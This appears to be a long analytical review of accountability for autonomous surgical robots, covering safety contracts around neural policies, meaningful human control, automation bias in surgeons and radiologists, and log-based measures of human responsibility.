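| Result | Network alone | Same network with contract | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the procedure | 12.27% | 90.47% | 94.27% |
| Ended within 50 micrometres of the target | 11.73% | 85.47% | 80.27% |
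| Ended within 35 micrometres of the target | 11.73% | 64.80% | 64.40% |
| Committed a serious violation | 3.27% | 0% | 0% |

The contract's rules help explain the jump in completed runs from 12% to 90%. A run counted as completed if the needle reached the insertion phase on an accurate line without a serious violation, whether or not it hit the target. With the contract, every run that got as far as entering the eye was also completed, because from then on the rules kept the needle on its line and, during entry, forced it to keep moving forward. The network controlled little except how fast the needle advanced. The late movements are easy to explain largely because ordinary code determines most of them.

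The network's input is a list of 48 numbers from the simulator, such as the needle's position, the target and the current phase. The robot also records each stage between that input and the final command, including the network's proposed command and the limits in force. From the stored observations, phases and network, the researchers recomputed 96,350 commands and matched every one exactly. They then switched off one rule at a time while keeping everything else the same. The command changed in the direction they had predicted in all 1,996 cases where the rule had been affecting it, and didn't change in 3,139 control cases. Here the explanation passed the test, which uses the same idea as changing SRT-H's instruction while holding the image fixed.

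But a command can obey every limit and still be wrong. The full system committed no serious violations, yet more than a third of its runs didn't end within 35 micrometres of the target. A contract for SRT-H might prevent the scissors from closing until the software has counted three clips on a tube, but it wouldn't protect the patient if all three clips were on the wrong tube.

You et al. say that their audit doesn't interpret the network's hidden representations or establish clinical safety. But a contract can narrow the question. If the needle went too deep, an investigator could check whether the network had proposed too large an advance, whether the limit had applied, and whether the measured depth had been right. This might well be enough to find the fault, even if nobody learns why the network proposed that advance.

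The rules also have to be applied to the right situation. In the simulation, the task software supplies the current phase, and there is no sensor noise or moving tissue. In a real operation, the phase can be harder to identify. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a learned policy for removing an appendix in a living body. The surgeon had to select the phase because the software meant to recognise it from video "collapsed" with the endoscope used in the operation. If a contract had depended on that software, it might have enforced the rules for the wrong phase. Having a surgeon select the phase avoids this and leaves a clear record of who made the choice, but it also makes the robot less autonomous.

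### Using only interpretable parts

Fiazza and Fiorini would go further than a contract and keep black boxes out of the finished robot's decisions. They argue that if nobody can trace an error to a decision, engineers can only compensate for the error's effects and can't correct its cause. They want neural networks to work only with interpretable building blocks, but would still allow opaque components as "scaffolding" during development. For example, an opaque network might help engineers find a good rule that the finished robot then uses without the network.

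STAR, the robot that joined pig intestine, is closer to this ideal than SRT-H. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, it combines model-based planning with a hand-written state machine, code that lists the robot's possible states and the conditions for moving between them. An engineer can look up which condition triggered a step. But STAR needed an enhanced endoscope and near-infrared markers on the tissue, whereas SRT-H used ordinary colour video and a standard type of surgical robot. Healthcare in Europe reports that Axel Krieger, who worked on both, compared STAR, the earlier robot, to a car driving along a carefully mapped route.

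*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that controls the camera during soft-tissue surgery. A neural network recognises the phase of the operation, the instruments and the tissue, and then what its developers call "transparent action selection logic" chooses the view. In live operations, the robot gave a consistently better view than human assistants and was associated with a lower workload. But being able to read the logic doesn't help much if the network gives it the wrong input and nobody can tell why. For example, the logic could show that the camera moved because the surgeon had started cutting, when the network had actually mistaken something else for cutting.

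The usual argument against restricting a robot in this way is that it may perform worse. Tissue varies so much between patients that handwritten rules may not cover it, and failures that are easier to explain don't help patients if they happen more often. A simulation by You and colleagues suggests that structure doesn't have to reduce performance and can improve it. When they removed the phase-specific rules and meanings from a version of their system and retrained it, the completion rate fell from 99.73% to 24.40%. However, they trained each version only once, in a simulator that always gave the robot the target's exact position. The result supports adding readable rules around a network for a task with clear geometry, but it is weak evidence that a robot could distinguish a duct from an artery without opaque networks.

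Fiazza and Fiorini also seem to expect a bit too much from readable parts. The Therac-25's engineers could read all of its hand-written software, but they didn't find the fault behind the Tyler overdoses until an operator remembered what she had typed. Readable code makes it possible to trace an error to a decision, but somebody still has to know which inputs to trace.

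## When does a supervising surgeon count as being in control?

After finding out why a robot moved as it did, an investigator still has to determine whether the surgeon was in control. "In control" can mean different things. It may mean that the hospital assigned her to supervise, which a staff list can prove, or that her actions affected the outcome, since the robot wouldn't have cut without her foot on the pedal. It may also mean that she had meaningful human control, which takes more evidence to establish than a staff list and pedal sensor data.

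Suppose the bone-milling robot relies on a camera that locates markers on the patient's leg. If someone blocks the camera's view, the software keeps using the last known position for up to two seconds, because the designers didn't want the robot to stop every time an assistant reached across the table. During one operation, an assistant leans over and blocks the camera, the leg slips, and the cutter goes three millimetres too deep before the camera finds the markers again and the robot stops. The surgeon had approved the path and kept her foot on the pedal throughout.

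The hospital had assigned her to supervise, and her actions clearly affected the outcome. Whether she had meaningful control is harder to say.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 argued that a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information, doesn't really control the weapon. Many governments and scholars adopted the phrase without a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply such a theory by adapting a philosophical account of when people are responsible for their actions. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

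A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. A thermometer tracks the temperature in this sense, because the mercury would have been lower in a colder room. To check whether the milling robot tracked the surgeon's reasons, an investigator therefore has to ask what it would have done in other circumstances:

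| Circumstance | What the surgeon would want | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| She moves the implant in the plan before approving it | A new path | Computes a new path |
| She lifts her foot | Stop | Stops |
| The leg slips in view of the camera | Stop | Stops |
| The leg slips while someone blocks the camera | Stop | Cuts for up to two more seconds |

The robot fails only in the last row, the case in which the patient was injured. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system needs to respond only well enough for its purpose, so the maker could argue that the robot meets the condition overall. That may be a fair description of the product, but it doesn't help much with this injury, because during those two seconds the cutter would have moved the same way whether or not the leg had slipped.

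Good past performance doesn't prove tracking either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well, but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs. SRT-H's planner might similarly have learned to name the left tube without learning to identify a duct.

Makers and hospitals can sometimes improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. Similarly, a clamp that holds the patient's leg still would help if a surgical robot can't respond to the leg moving.

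The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in an autonomous system's design or use to be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The idea is that responsibility can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control her car at the moment of a crash, but she is responsible because she decided to drink when she knew she would be driving.

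This differs from the traceability of a record. An investigator with a complete log could trace every movement of the cutter to its cause and still find that nobody involved had understood the robot.

In the milling case, suppose the engineer who chose the two-second delay knew a leg might slip in that time, but assumed the surgeon would watch the leg and answer for the result. The surgeon knew she would answer for the result, but believed the robot stopped as soon as it lost sight of the markers. Each had half of what tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it, and call the outcome a responsibility gap.

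Training could have closed this gap. If the surgeon had learned about the delay and practised watching for it, she would have met the condition herself. If she had skipped the training, her responsibility would trace back to that choice, as the drunk driver's does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. A surgeon can reasonably ask whether the robot stops when it loses the markers, but she is unlikely to ask about a two-second delay if nothing in the manual suggests there is one.

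The people in the room have to be the ones who understand the robot's limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. It works for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told. Similarly, an orthopaedic team that has learned to keep its arms out of the camera's view might have good control of the robot, while a replacement team that hasn't learned this might not, even though the robot is the same.

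This theory is about whether a system is under human control, and the human doesn't have to be the surgeon. If the engineer had understood the delay and accepted responsibility for it, the robot would have met the tracing condition even though the surgeon knew nothing about the delay. To find out whether the surgeon was in control, an investigator has to apply both conditions to her specifically.

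A surgeon can have meaningful control over a bad operation. If she knowingly uses a robot for a procedure it can't do safely, she may be fully in control, and that control is a reason to blame her.

### How the required control changes with autonomy and tissue

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed application to surgery in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*. They use Yang and colleagues' levels of autonomy and stop at Level 3 because they considered more autonomous robots too remote to discuss without speculation.

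| Level | What meaningful control requires of the surgeon |
|---|---|
| 0 | She directs every movement and can notice if the software's tremor filter distorts what she intended |
| 1 | She can override the robot when it resists or corrects her movement |
| 2 | She monitors the task with her hands free and takes over promptly if necessary |
| 3 | She understands why the robot proposes a plan, can compare it with the alternatives, and decides in time |

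Ficuciello and colleagues argue that robots at the same level can still need different amounts of supervision. At Level 1, the robot enforces a boundary that either a surgeon drew or the robot generated with a method it learned from data. A learned boundary is less certain, so the surgeon has to check it more often.

At Level 2, how closely a surgeon must supervise the robot depends heavily on the tissue. Ficuciello and colleagues compare ROBODOC, which mills bone, with STAR, which joins intestine. (They put ROBODOC at Level 2, although Lee and colleagues put its successor at Level 3.) Because bone is rigid, the surgeon can predict fairly well what the robot should be doing a minute later. Intestine moves, so she has to look more often and judge whether the robot's adjustments to its plan are right. A level of attention that counts as control over a bone-milling robot may therefore be too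 little for one that sutures intestine.

At Level 3, the surgeon may need an explanation of the plan. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest adding explanation modules to robots, especially those that learned their strategies from data. The modules would help only if their explanations were true, which is hard to establish for a neural network.

Ficuciello and colleagues also identify a conflict in microsurgery. Few surgeons can join tiny blood vessels, so one reason to automate the task is to let less experienced surgeons offer the procedure. But if only an expert can tell that the robot is placing a stitch badly, the surgeons who would benefit most from the robot are the least able to supervise it. They ask whether special training could solve this, but leave the question open.

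In some emergencies, waiting for a surgeon might harm the patient. For example, a robot might one day be able to stabilise someone with a bleeding aneurysm faster than a surgeon could review its plan. Ficuciello and colleagues consider letting such a robot start by default, with a short window for a veto. They also consider removing the surgeon's power to intervene in a few narrowly defined tasks, which they call "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place between Levels 3 and 4. The surgeon would not be in control during such a task, but the robot might still meet the tracing condition if the people who decided when it may act understood the robot and accepted responsibility.

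Ficuciello and colleagues reason from examples and don't test their policies. They also don't give numbers, such as how often a surgeon should look at a suture or how long a veto window should last, so a hospital would have to work these out for each robot.

Other literature on health care offers hospitals little more guidance. In *Outgrowing the infancy?*, Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023) summarise their systematic review of meaningful human control (MHC) in health and conclude that the concept is still in its infancy there. Some of the work they found treats it superficially, and only a few publications discuss a specific use in detail. They warn of "MHC-washing", where a product carries the MHC label but the label has no practical consequences.

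Hille and colleagues also point out that health care involves many people with different values, including patients, relatives and staff other than doctors. This complicates the tracking condition, because someone has to decide beforehand whose reasons the robot should respond to. For example, an anaesthetist might want the robot to pause because the patient's blood pressure is falling, while the surgeon wants it to finish the cut. Hille and colleagues propose examining enabling, enacting and evaluating control separately. For a surgical robot, this would presumably mean giving the surgeon what she needs before the operation, seeing whether she uses it during the operation, and evaluating her control afterwards.

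Writers on ethics are also often vague about what the machines can do. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2024) reviewed 66 publications in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* and identified responsibility and control as one of seven main themes. They had planned to select publications by level of autonomy, but this proved difficult because many described the robots' capabilities only loosely. If the required control depends on the robot's function and the tissue, general statements that "the surgeon must remain in control" are of limited use.

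### What a supervisor needs

Both theories imply that a supervising surgeon is in control only if she has information, time, competence and a working way to intervene. For example, a surgeon who sees an error immediately but can't stop the robot isn't in control of it.

The information has to include signs that the robot is wrong. In the milling case, a screen showing the cutter on the planned path would have looked normal, because the software was using an old position for the leg. The surgeon needed either a message that the camera had lost the markers or a clear view of the leg. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), a review of software that labels anatomy during gallbladder removal, recommends that displays distinguish structures the software has confirmed from those it has only inferred. It also advises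 against "green-light language" that seems to authorise cutting, and in favour of letting the surgeon hide the overlay and see the plain video.

Whether the surgeon has enough time is partly a matter of arithmetic. She can prevent an injury only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the robot to stop < time until the injury

Suppose the cutter is 4 millimetres from a ligament and advancing at 5 millimetres per second. If the surgeon takes 0.7 seconds to notice the problem, decide and lift her foot off the pedal, and the cutter takes another 0.2 seconds to stop, it travels up to 4.5 millimetres and damages the ligament. At 2 millimetres per second, it stops within 1.8 millimetres and misses the ligament. The surgeon has control over the outcome only at the slower speed, even though her reaction time is the same. The Therac-25 could deliver a massive radiation overdose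 in under a second, so its operator had practically no chance to interrupt one, however carefully she watched.

Competence includes being able to continue without the robot. If a surgeon stops a robot halfway through joining two pieces of intestine, somebody has to finish the join by hand. *The digital scalpel* (2026) warns that surgeons may lose manual skills as they come to rely on automation, as pilots have with autopilots. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) proposes testing whether trainees still perform well when the guidance is switched off. Hospitals could apply the same test to supervising surgeons.

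Surgeons need a way to intervene that is safe as well as available. Stopping a cutter is usually harmless, but freezing an arm with a clip half closed on an artery might be worse than letting it finish. Surgeons also need the authority to intervene, which is why Marano and colleagues want teams to decide in advance who may veto an automated function. The review of anatomy software adds that surgeons should be able to document when they disagree with it. Such a record would be useful evidence after an injury, because a log of approvals alone can't show that a surgeon had doubts.

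The EU AI Act's article on human oversight requires several of the same abilities, but a surgeon supervising a robot that provides them can still miss its errors.

### Do surgeons catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation from an AI tool.

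In an experiment by Morais, Godbole and colleagues, published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026, 19 surgeons judged 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. Overlays on the frames suggested where to cut, but they were mock-ups, not the output of a real AI system. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones.

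The first percentage is alarming, but it doesn't show by itself how well the surgeons could tell the overlays apart. Someone who rejected every overlay would catch all the errors without being able to recognise any of them. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good from bad from the general tendency to say yes. It measures the ability with a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

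d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) ≈ 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The model assumes that each overlay looks right to the surgeon to some degree, and that she accepts it if it looks right enough. Correct overlays look better on average, but the two groups overlap, and d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the surgeon can't tell correct overlays from incorrect ones. With a d′ of 0.47, a surgeon who saw one of each side by side would pick the correct one about 63% of the time. She would be right 50% of the time by guessing, and 92% of the time with a d′ of 2.

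STITCHES also reports an overall accuracy of 65.4%. If this figure covers the same decisions, about 160 of the overlays, or 69%, were correct. A surgeon who accepted every overlay without looking would then have been right slightly more often than the surgeons in the experiment.

By the same arithmetic, an overlay had a 69% chance of being correct before a surgeon judged it, and about a 74% chance if the surgeon accepted it. If surgeons approve robots' plans in the same way, the "approved" flag in the milling robot's log is very weak evidence that the plan was good.

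These numbers are rough. Even if every decision had been independent, the data would be compatible with a d′ from about 0.1 to 0.8. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each surgeon made many decisions.

Pooling the surgeons' answers can also make them look less able than they are. Suppose one surgeon accepts 95% of correct overlays and 80% of incorrect ones, and a more sceptical colleague accepts 50% and 21%. Each has a d′ of about 0.8. If they judge equal numbers of overlays, their pooled rates are 72.5% and 50.5%, which give a d′ of only 0.59. The surgeons in Morais and colleagues' study may have differed in this way.

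The experiment was artificial because it used still images. In an operation, a surgeon can move the camera or pull on the tissue to see what is behind it, and a mistake has consequences. But the surgeons in the experiment had nothing else to attend to, so a busy surgeon might catch even fewer errors. The acceptance rates also don't show that the overlays misled anyone, since some surgeons might have chosen the same wrong place to cut on a plain image. To measure automation bias, researchers have to compare people's judgements with and without the machine's advice.

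A mammography study published in *Radiology* made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Their eyes also made fewer fixations on these cases, and their gazes were shorter. This matters for supervision because it suggests that the radiologists partly stopped looking, so they may never have seen the evidence that would have contradicted the AI. The effect is large, but the test was small. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that it used 60 mammograms and that the AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them.

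Clinicians sometimes abandon a correct decision to follow a computer's wrong advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (2023) cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which this happened in 6% of cases. The review raises the issue because radiotherapy departments increasingly use software to outline tumours and plan doses, and a clinician then has to approve the result.

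Plausible reasoning from a machine may be particularly hard to reject. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) describes an experiment by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. After seeing expert answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from positive to negative and only 2.59% from negative to positive, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too strict. The experiment did not involve a robot, but a surgeon who has to approve a robot's plan and sees its explanation could easily make the same mistake.

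*AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Surgeons watched videos of operations, with or without AI overlays, and recorded an injury whenever they believed one had occurred. The overlays didn't increase false reports. In one video, recognition of the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −7.4 to 20.8, so the overlays may have helped a lot or done slight harm. Among surgeons with a certificate in endoscopic surgery, 70.4% recognised the injury with AI and 84.6% without it. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the idea that overlays distract experts is speculative. The surgeons in this study had to find the injury themselves, whereas Morais and colleagues' surgeons only had to accept or reject a suggestion. This may be one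 reason the results look better, and it would be worth testing when designing a robot's approval screen.

None of these experiments required anyone to take over from a moving robot. A supervising surgeon may have to watch for an hour while nothing goes wrong, then react within a second. *The digital scalpel* cites research in aviation, nuclear power and process control which found that operators became worse at detecting an automated system's errors once they trusted it enough. Fiazza and Fiorini's claim that surgeons can't stay attentive for hours while a robot works is plausible, but they infer it from general human limitations rather than measuring it. Researchers could test the claim by having surgeons supervise a robot on practice models for several hours, introducing a rare fault, and measuring how far the tool travels before the surgeons stop it.

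### Who should answer for what the surgeon can't check?

Fiazza and Fiorini argue that regulation makes the problem worse. They say regulators accept a doctor's decisions by default but require a maker to prove that a machine's decisions are safe, sometimes to a standard several orders of magnitude stricter than the one for humans. Makers therefore have an incentive to leave decisions with the surgeon even when she isn't well placed to make them, which Fiazza and Fiorini call "offsetting to the human". In the milling case, the maker could avoid proving that the robot copes with hidden markers by writing in the manual that the surgeon must watch the leg at all times. This might satisfy a certifier, but it wouldn't help a surgeon who can't see the leg under the surgical drapes.

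One proposal would divide responsibility at the interface between surgeon and robot. Developers and certifiers would be responsible for the robot's decisions. The surgeon would be responsible for using the robot as the interface specifies, and for stepping in when it visibly violates that specification. The robot's prompts would tell her what to check. If the screen had shown "Markers hidden, check leg" and the surgeon had ignored it, she would be at least partly responsible for the injury. If the robot had shown nothing, the developers and certifiers would be responsible.

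Ficuciello and colleagues give the surgeon a more lasting role. They argue that robots can't be morally responsible for anything, so people have to oversee them and prevent harm. In their view, the surgeon might be responsible for harm if she supervised carelessly and better supervision might have prevented it. If she can show that she did her duty, the responsibility may lie with someone else.

The two sides would therefore probably agree about many individual injuries. They disagree more about the surgeon's role. Fiazza and Fiorini see human supervision as a temporary support that engineers can remove once robots are good enough. Ficuciello and colleagues treat it as an ethical requirement, with a possible exception for certain emergencies.

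One good reason to keep a responsible surgeon in the room, at least for now, is that she can respond to events the designers didn't foresee. Responsibility might also make her more attentive, and the review of radiotherapy planning lists emphasizing human accountability as one possible way to reduce automation bias. The main weakness of relying on prompts is that a robot can give one only if it detects a possible problem. The radiologists who missed cancers looked less carefully because their AI had wrongly reported nothing suspicious. A surgeon who has learned to wait for prompts could be just as vulnerable when the robot doesn't detect its own error.

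Making a surgeon responsible doesn't give her information she lacks. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure over which she had little control, and this protects the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

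The surgeon in the milling case could easily become a moral crumple zone. The log shows that she approved the path and had her foot on the pedal at the moment of the injury, but not that the training omitted the delay or that the engineer assumed she would be watching the leg.

A surgeon who ignores a clear warning may deserve the blame, so Elish's concept doesn't excuse every operator. To judge whether blame is deserved, an investigator can check whether the surgeon had the information, time, competence and means to prevent the injury. This requires her training records and a record of what her screen showed, as well as the log. If the first visible sign of trouble came 0.5 seconds before the injury, and she and the robot together needed 0.9 seconds to stop the cutter, she couldn't have prevented the injury by reacting, even if she was officially in control.

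## Can human control be measured from the records?

Engineers have proposed several ways to calculate how much control a surgeon had from the robot's log, each giving a single number that would be convenient for a court or regulator. Most of them measure how much the surgeon affected what happened, which is different from how well she supervised the robot.

### Who issued each command?

In the most basic record of control, the robot logs whether each command came from the surgeon or the software, and the time of every handover between them. If the log is complete and unaltered, an investigator can add up how long each was in control and count how often the surgeon took over.

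A single label for who is in control at each moment is often too coarse. *Raven* (2019), an article about a research platform for surgical robotics, notes that automated functions may trade control with the surgeon, or control some of a tool's movements while she controls others. *Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot Based on Context-Aware Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does both. It runs on a research version of the da Vinci and moves pegs between positions, a standard training exercise. The robot can take over the tool's position, but the tool's orientation always follows the operator's hand.

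The software in this system also determines whether the robot or the operator is in control. A neural network sorts the camera images into three phases: movement to the next target, fine work with one hand, and fine work with both hands. The robot positions the tool in the first phase, and the operator positions it in the other two. The network classified 97.7% of its test images correctly, so it will sometimes switch control at the wrong moment. The log therefore has to include what triggered each handover.

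Suppose a similar robot produces this log while a surgeon is suturing:

| Time | Position controlled by | Orientation controlled by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:00 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Task started |
| 10:02:50 | Robot | Surgeon | Network recognised "move to next target" |
| 10:02:56 | Surgeon | Surgeon | Network recognised "local operation" |
| 10:03:40 | | | Task ended |

The surgeon positioned the tool for 94 of the 100 seconds, but that figure is nearly useless if the needle scratched an artery during the other six. The log also doesn't record whether she noticed the handover or believed she was still steering.

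Command sources are even less informative for a robot that works under supervision. The bone-milling robot's log would list the software as the source of every movement and the surgeon as the source of the approval and the pedal signal. The log would be the same whether or not she was watching the leg.

### How much of a blended movement is the surgeon's?

Sometimes a movement has two sources at once. The usual way to combine them is a weighted average:

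u = αh + (1 − α)r

Here h is the human's command, r is the robot's, and u is the command the motors carry out. The weight α ranges from 0, full robot control, to 1, full human control. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) calls this kind of blending a de facto standard and notes that much of the research on shared control consists of new rules of thumb for choosing the weights. Zhang and colleagues use intermediate values of α when the network's estimate of the task phase is uncertain.

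An investigator first has to check whether α in a particular log is the human's weight or the robot's, because an entry of "α = 0.8" could give most of the weight to either. Zhang and colleagues use α for the human's weight, while *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses it for the robot's.

It is tempting to treat the human's weight as her share of the control. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) sets α to 0.5 and interprets this as the human and the robot contributing equally. But if both command the same movement, α has no effect at all. Replacing h with r in the formula gives u = r for every value of α. More generally, the difference between what happened and what the robot would have done by itself at that moment is

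u − r = α(h − r)

So the surgeon's effect depends on her weight and on how much she disagreed with the robot. In these examples, the commands are speeds in millimetres per second, and a negative number means the opposite direction:

| Surgeon's weight α | Surgeon's command h | Robot's command r | Result u | Surgeon's effect u − r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
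| 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

The surgeon in the last row has a small weight but changes the movement about 11 times as much as the surgeon in the row above. She still doesn't get what she wants, because the tool keeps moving in the robot's direction.

A guaranteed minimum weight for the human can be similarly misleading. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* caps the robot's weight at 0.8 so that the human always has some control. If the weight stayed at 0.8 and the user commanded the opposite movement at the same speed, the robot would continue in its own direction at 60% of its intended speed. To stop it, she would have to command a movement four times as fast as the robot's. But the robot's weight depends on its confidence about what she wants, so it would presumably fall as she resisted, and an investigator would have to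 find out how quickly.

In other systems, the human's weight responds directly to what she does. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a way to correct a robot while it runs a learned policy. The software gives the human more weight if her command differs from the robot's, if she moves her control device a long way, or if the policy is uncertain. It also smooths the weight over time. A low human weight in the log may only mean that she agreed with the robot and was pressing lightly. She could have taken control by pressing harder.

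The weight is therefore a setting inside the controller, and an auditor can learn little about the surgeon's contribution from a log that stores the weight without h and r. When h and r agree, even all three numbers are not enough to establish why. The same record could result if the surgeon judged for herself that the movement was right, if she relaxed and let the robot guide her hand, or if the robot worked out its command from hers.

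Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, propose a partial measure of a person's sense of agency, the feeling that their actions are controlling events. It is the angle between the command the person gives and the one the robot carries out, which a robot could calculate as it moves. In their study, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards objects. More robot autonomy improved performance but weakened people's sense of agency.

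Suppose a user commands a movement to the right and the robot commands one upwards at the same speed. With equal weights, the arm moves diagonally, at an angle of 45 degrees to the user's command. If the user's weight is 0.2, the angle is about 76 degrees. Measuring the angle could help an investigator find the moments when a robot overruled a surgeon. But when the two commands agree, the angle is zero at any weight, so it has the same limitation as α.

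People can also feel less in control than they are. In Collier and colleagues' system, the arm moves only while the user moves the joystick, and the joystick sets the arm's speed. The user can therefore stop the arm at any time by letting go, even if the robot fully controls its direction.

### The responsibility score

The blending formula doesn't apply when a surgeon approves or rejects a robot's proposals. For such cases, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure based on information theory. They ask how much of the uncertainty about the final decision remains once someone knows everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. In the simplest case, where the person sees a recommendation Y and makes the final decision Z, the human's share of causal responsibility is

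Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has 0. H(Z|Y) is the entropy that remains once the recommendation is known. The score is 0 if the recommendation always determines the decision, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision.

Suppose a robot recommends clipping a vessel in half of its decisions and continuing to dissect in the other half. The surgeon overrides 2% of each kind. Her final decisions are then also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

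H(Z|Y) = −0.02 × log₂(0.02) − 0.98 × log₂(0.98) ≈ 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14

The score is therefore about 0.14. It is higher than the override rate because a rare override is hard to predict, and the formula weights unpredictable decisions heavily.

Two hypothetical surgeons each supervise 1,000 of these decisions, 20 of which the robot gets wrong. The first overrides exactly those 20, while the second overrides 20 at random and catches 0.4 errors on average, because 2% of the recommendations are wrong. Both spread their overrides evenly over the two kinds of recommendation.

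| | First surgeon | Second surgeon (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 20 | 0.4 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 19.6 |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 39.2 |
| Responsibility score | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Without supervision, the robot would have made 20 wrong decisions. The first surgeon prevents all 20 and the second nearly doubles the number, but both surgeons get the same score.

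The score gives even stranger results in other cases. A surgeon who ignores the robot and tosses a coin gets a 1. One who reverses every recommendation gets a 0, because the recommendation still predicts her decision perfectly. A surgeon who carefully checks a robot that never makes a mistake also gets a 0, as does one who approves everything without checking anything.

The formula attributes to the human all the uncertainty that the automation leaves, whatever caused it. This is defensible because Douer and Meyer set out to measure a person's causal contribution. In their calculations, they also assume a rational person who makes the best use of the available information, so she wouldn't override the automation at random. But they suggest using the score to measure how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. The surgeon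 who checks a faultless robot is a problem for that proposal, since she would have stepped in if anything had been wrong.

The model is more useful for showing designers that a surgeon with the final say may still contribute very little. In Douer and Meyer's example of a weapon that classifies targets, the human's share falls below 20% once the automation is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. They also find that it can make no difference whether the human must approve each action or can only veto it, because the flow of information is the same. However, the model ignores time, and the difference probably matters when a surgeon has only half a second to veto a cut.

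Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted scores correlated strongly with the scores calculated from people's behaviour and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task but had a much better system, who relied on it too little and took on more responsibility than was optimal. This is a milder version of the second surgeon's behaviour. A minimum score would therefore be a poor legal requirement, because a hospital could meet it by encouraging surgeons to override the system more often.

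### Scoring a single decision

An average over many decisions can't show how much the human or the system contributed to one injury. Douer and Meyer (2023) accept this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and add two measures for single events. If the system acted entirely on its own, as in automatic emergency braking, the human's contribution is zero. Otherwise, one measure estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observations. The other estimates how reasonable the decision was, given what the person knew.

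In their worked example, an alert system reports something that is present in 20% of cases. The alert alone would put the probability at 72%, while the operator's own observation alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two properly gives 8%, which is much closer to the operator's estimate, so the measure attributes 79% of the information to the operator. The operator ignores the alert, but the alert turns out to be right. The decision still gets the highest possible score for reasonableness, because ignoring the alert had the better expected result.

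That is a fairer way to judge a surgeon than by the outcome alone, but it requires numbers for what the surgeon saw, how reliable her judgement was and how bad she considered each kind of mistake. No robot's log contains these numbers. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that people's actions are usually all that anyone can observe.

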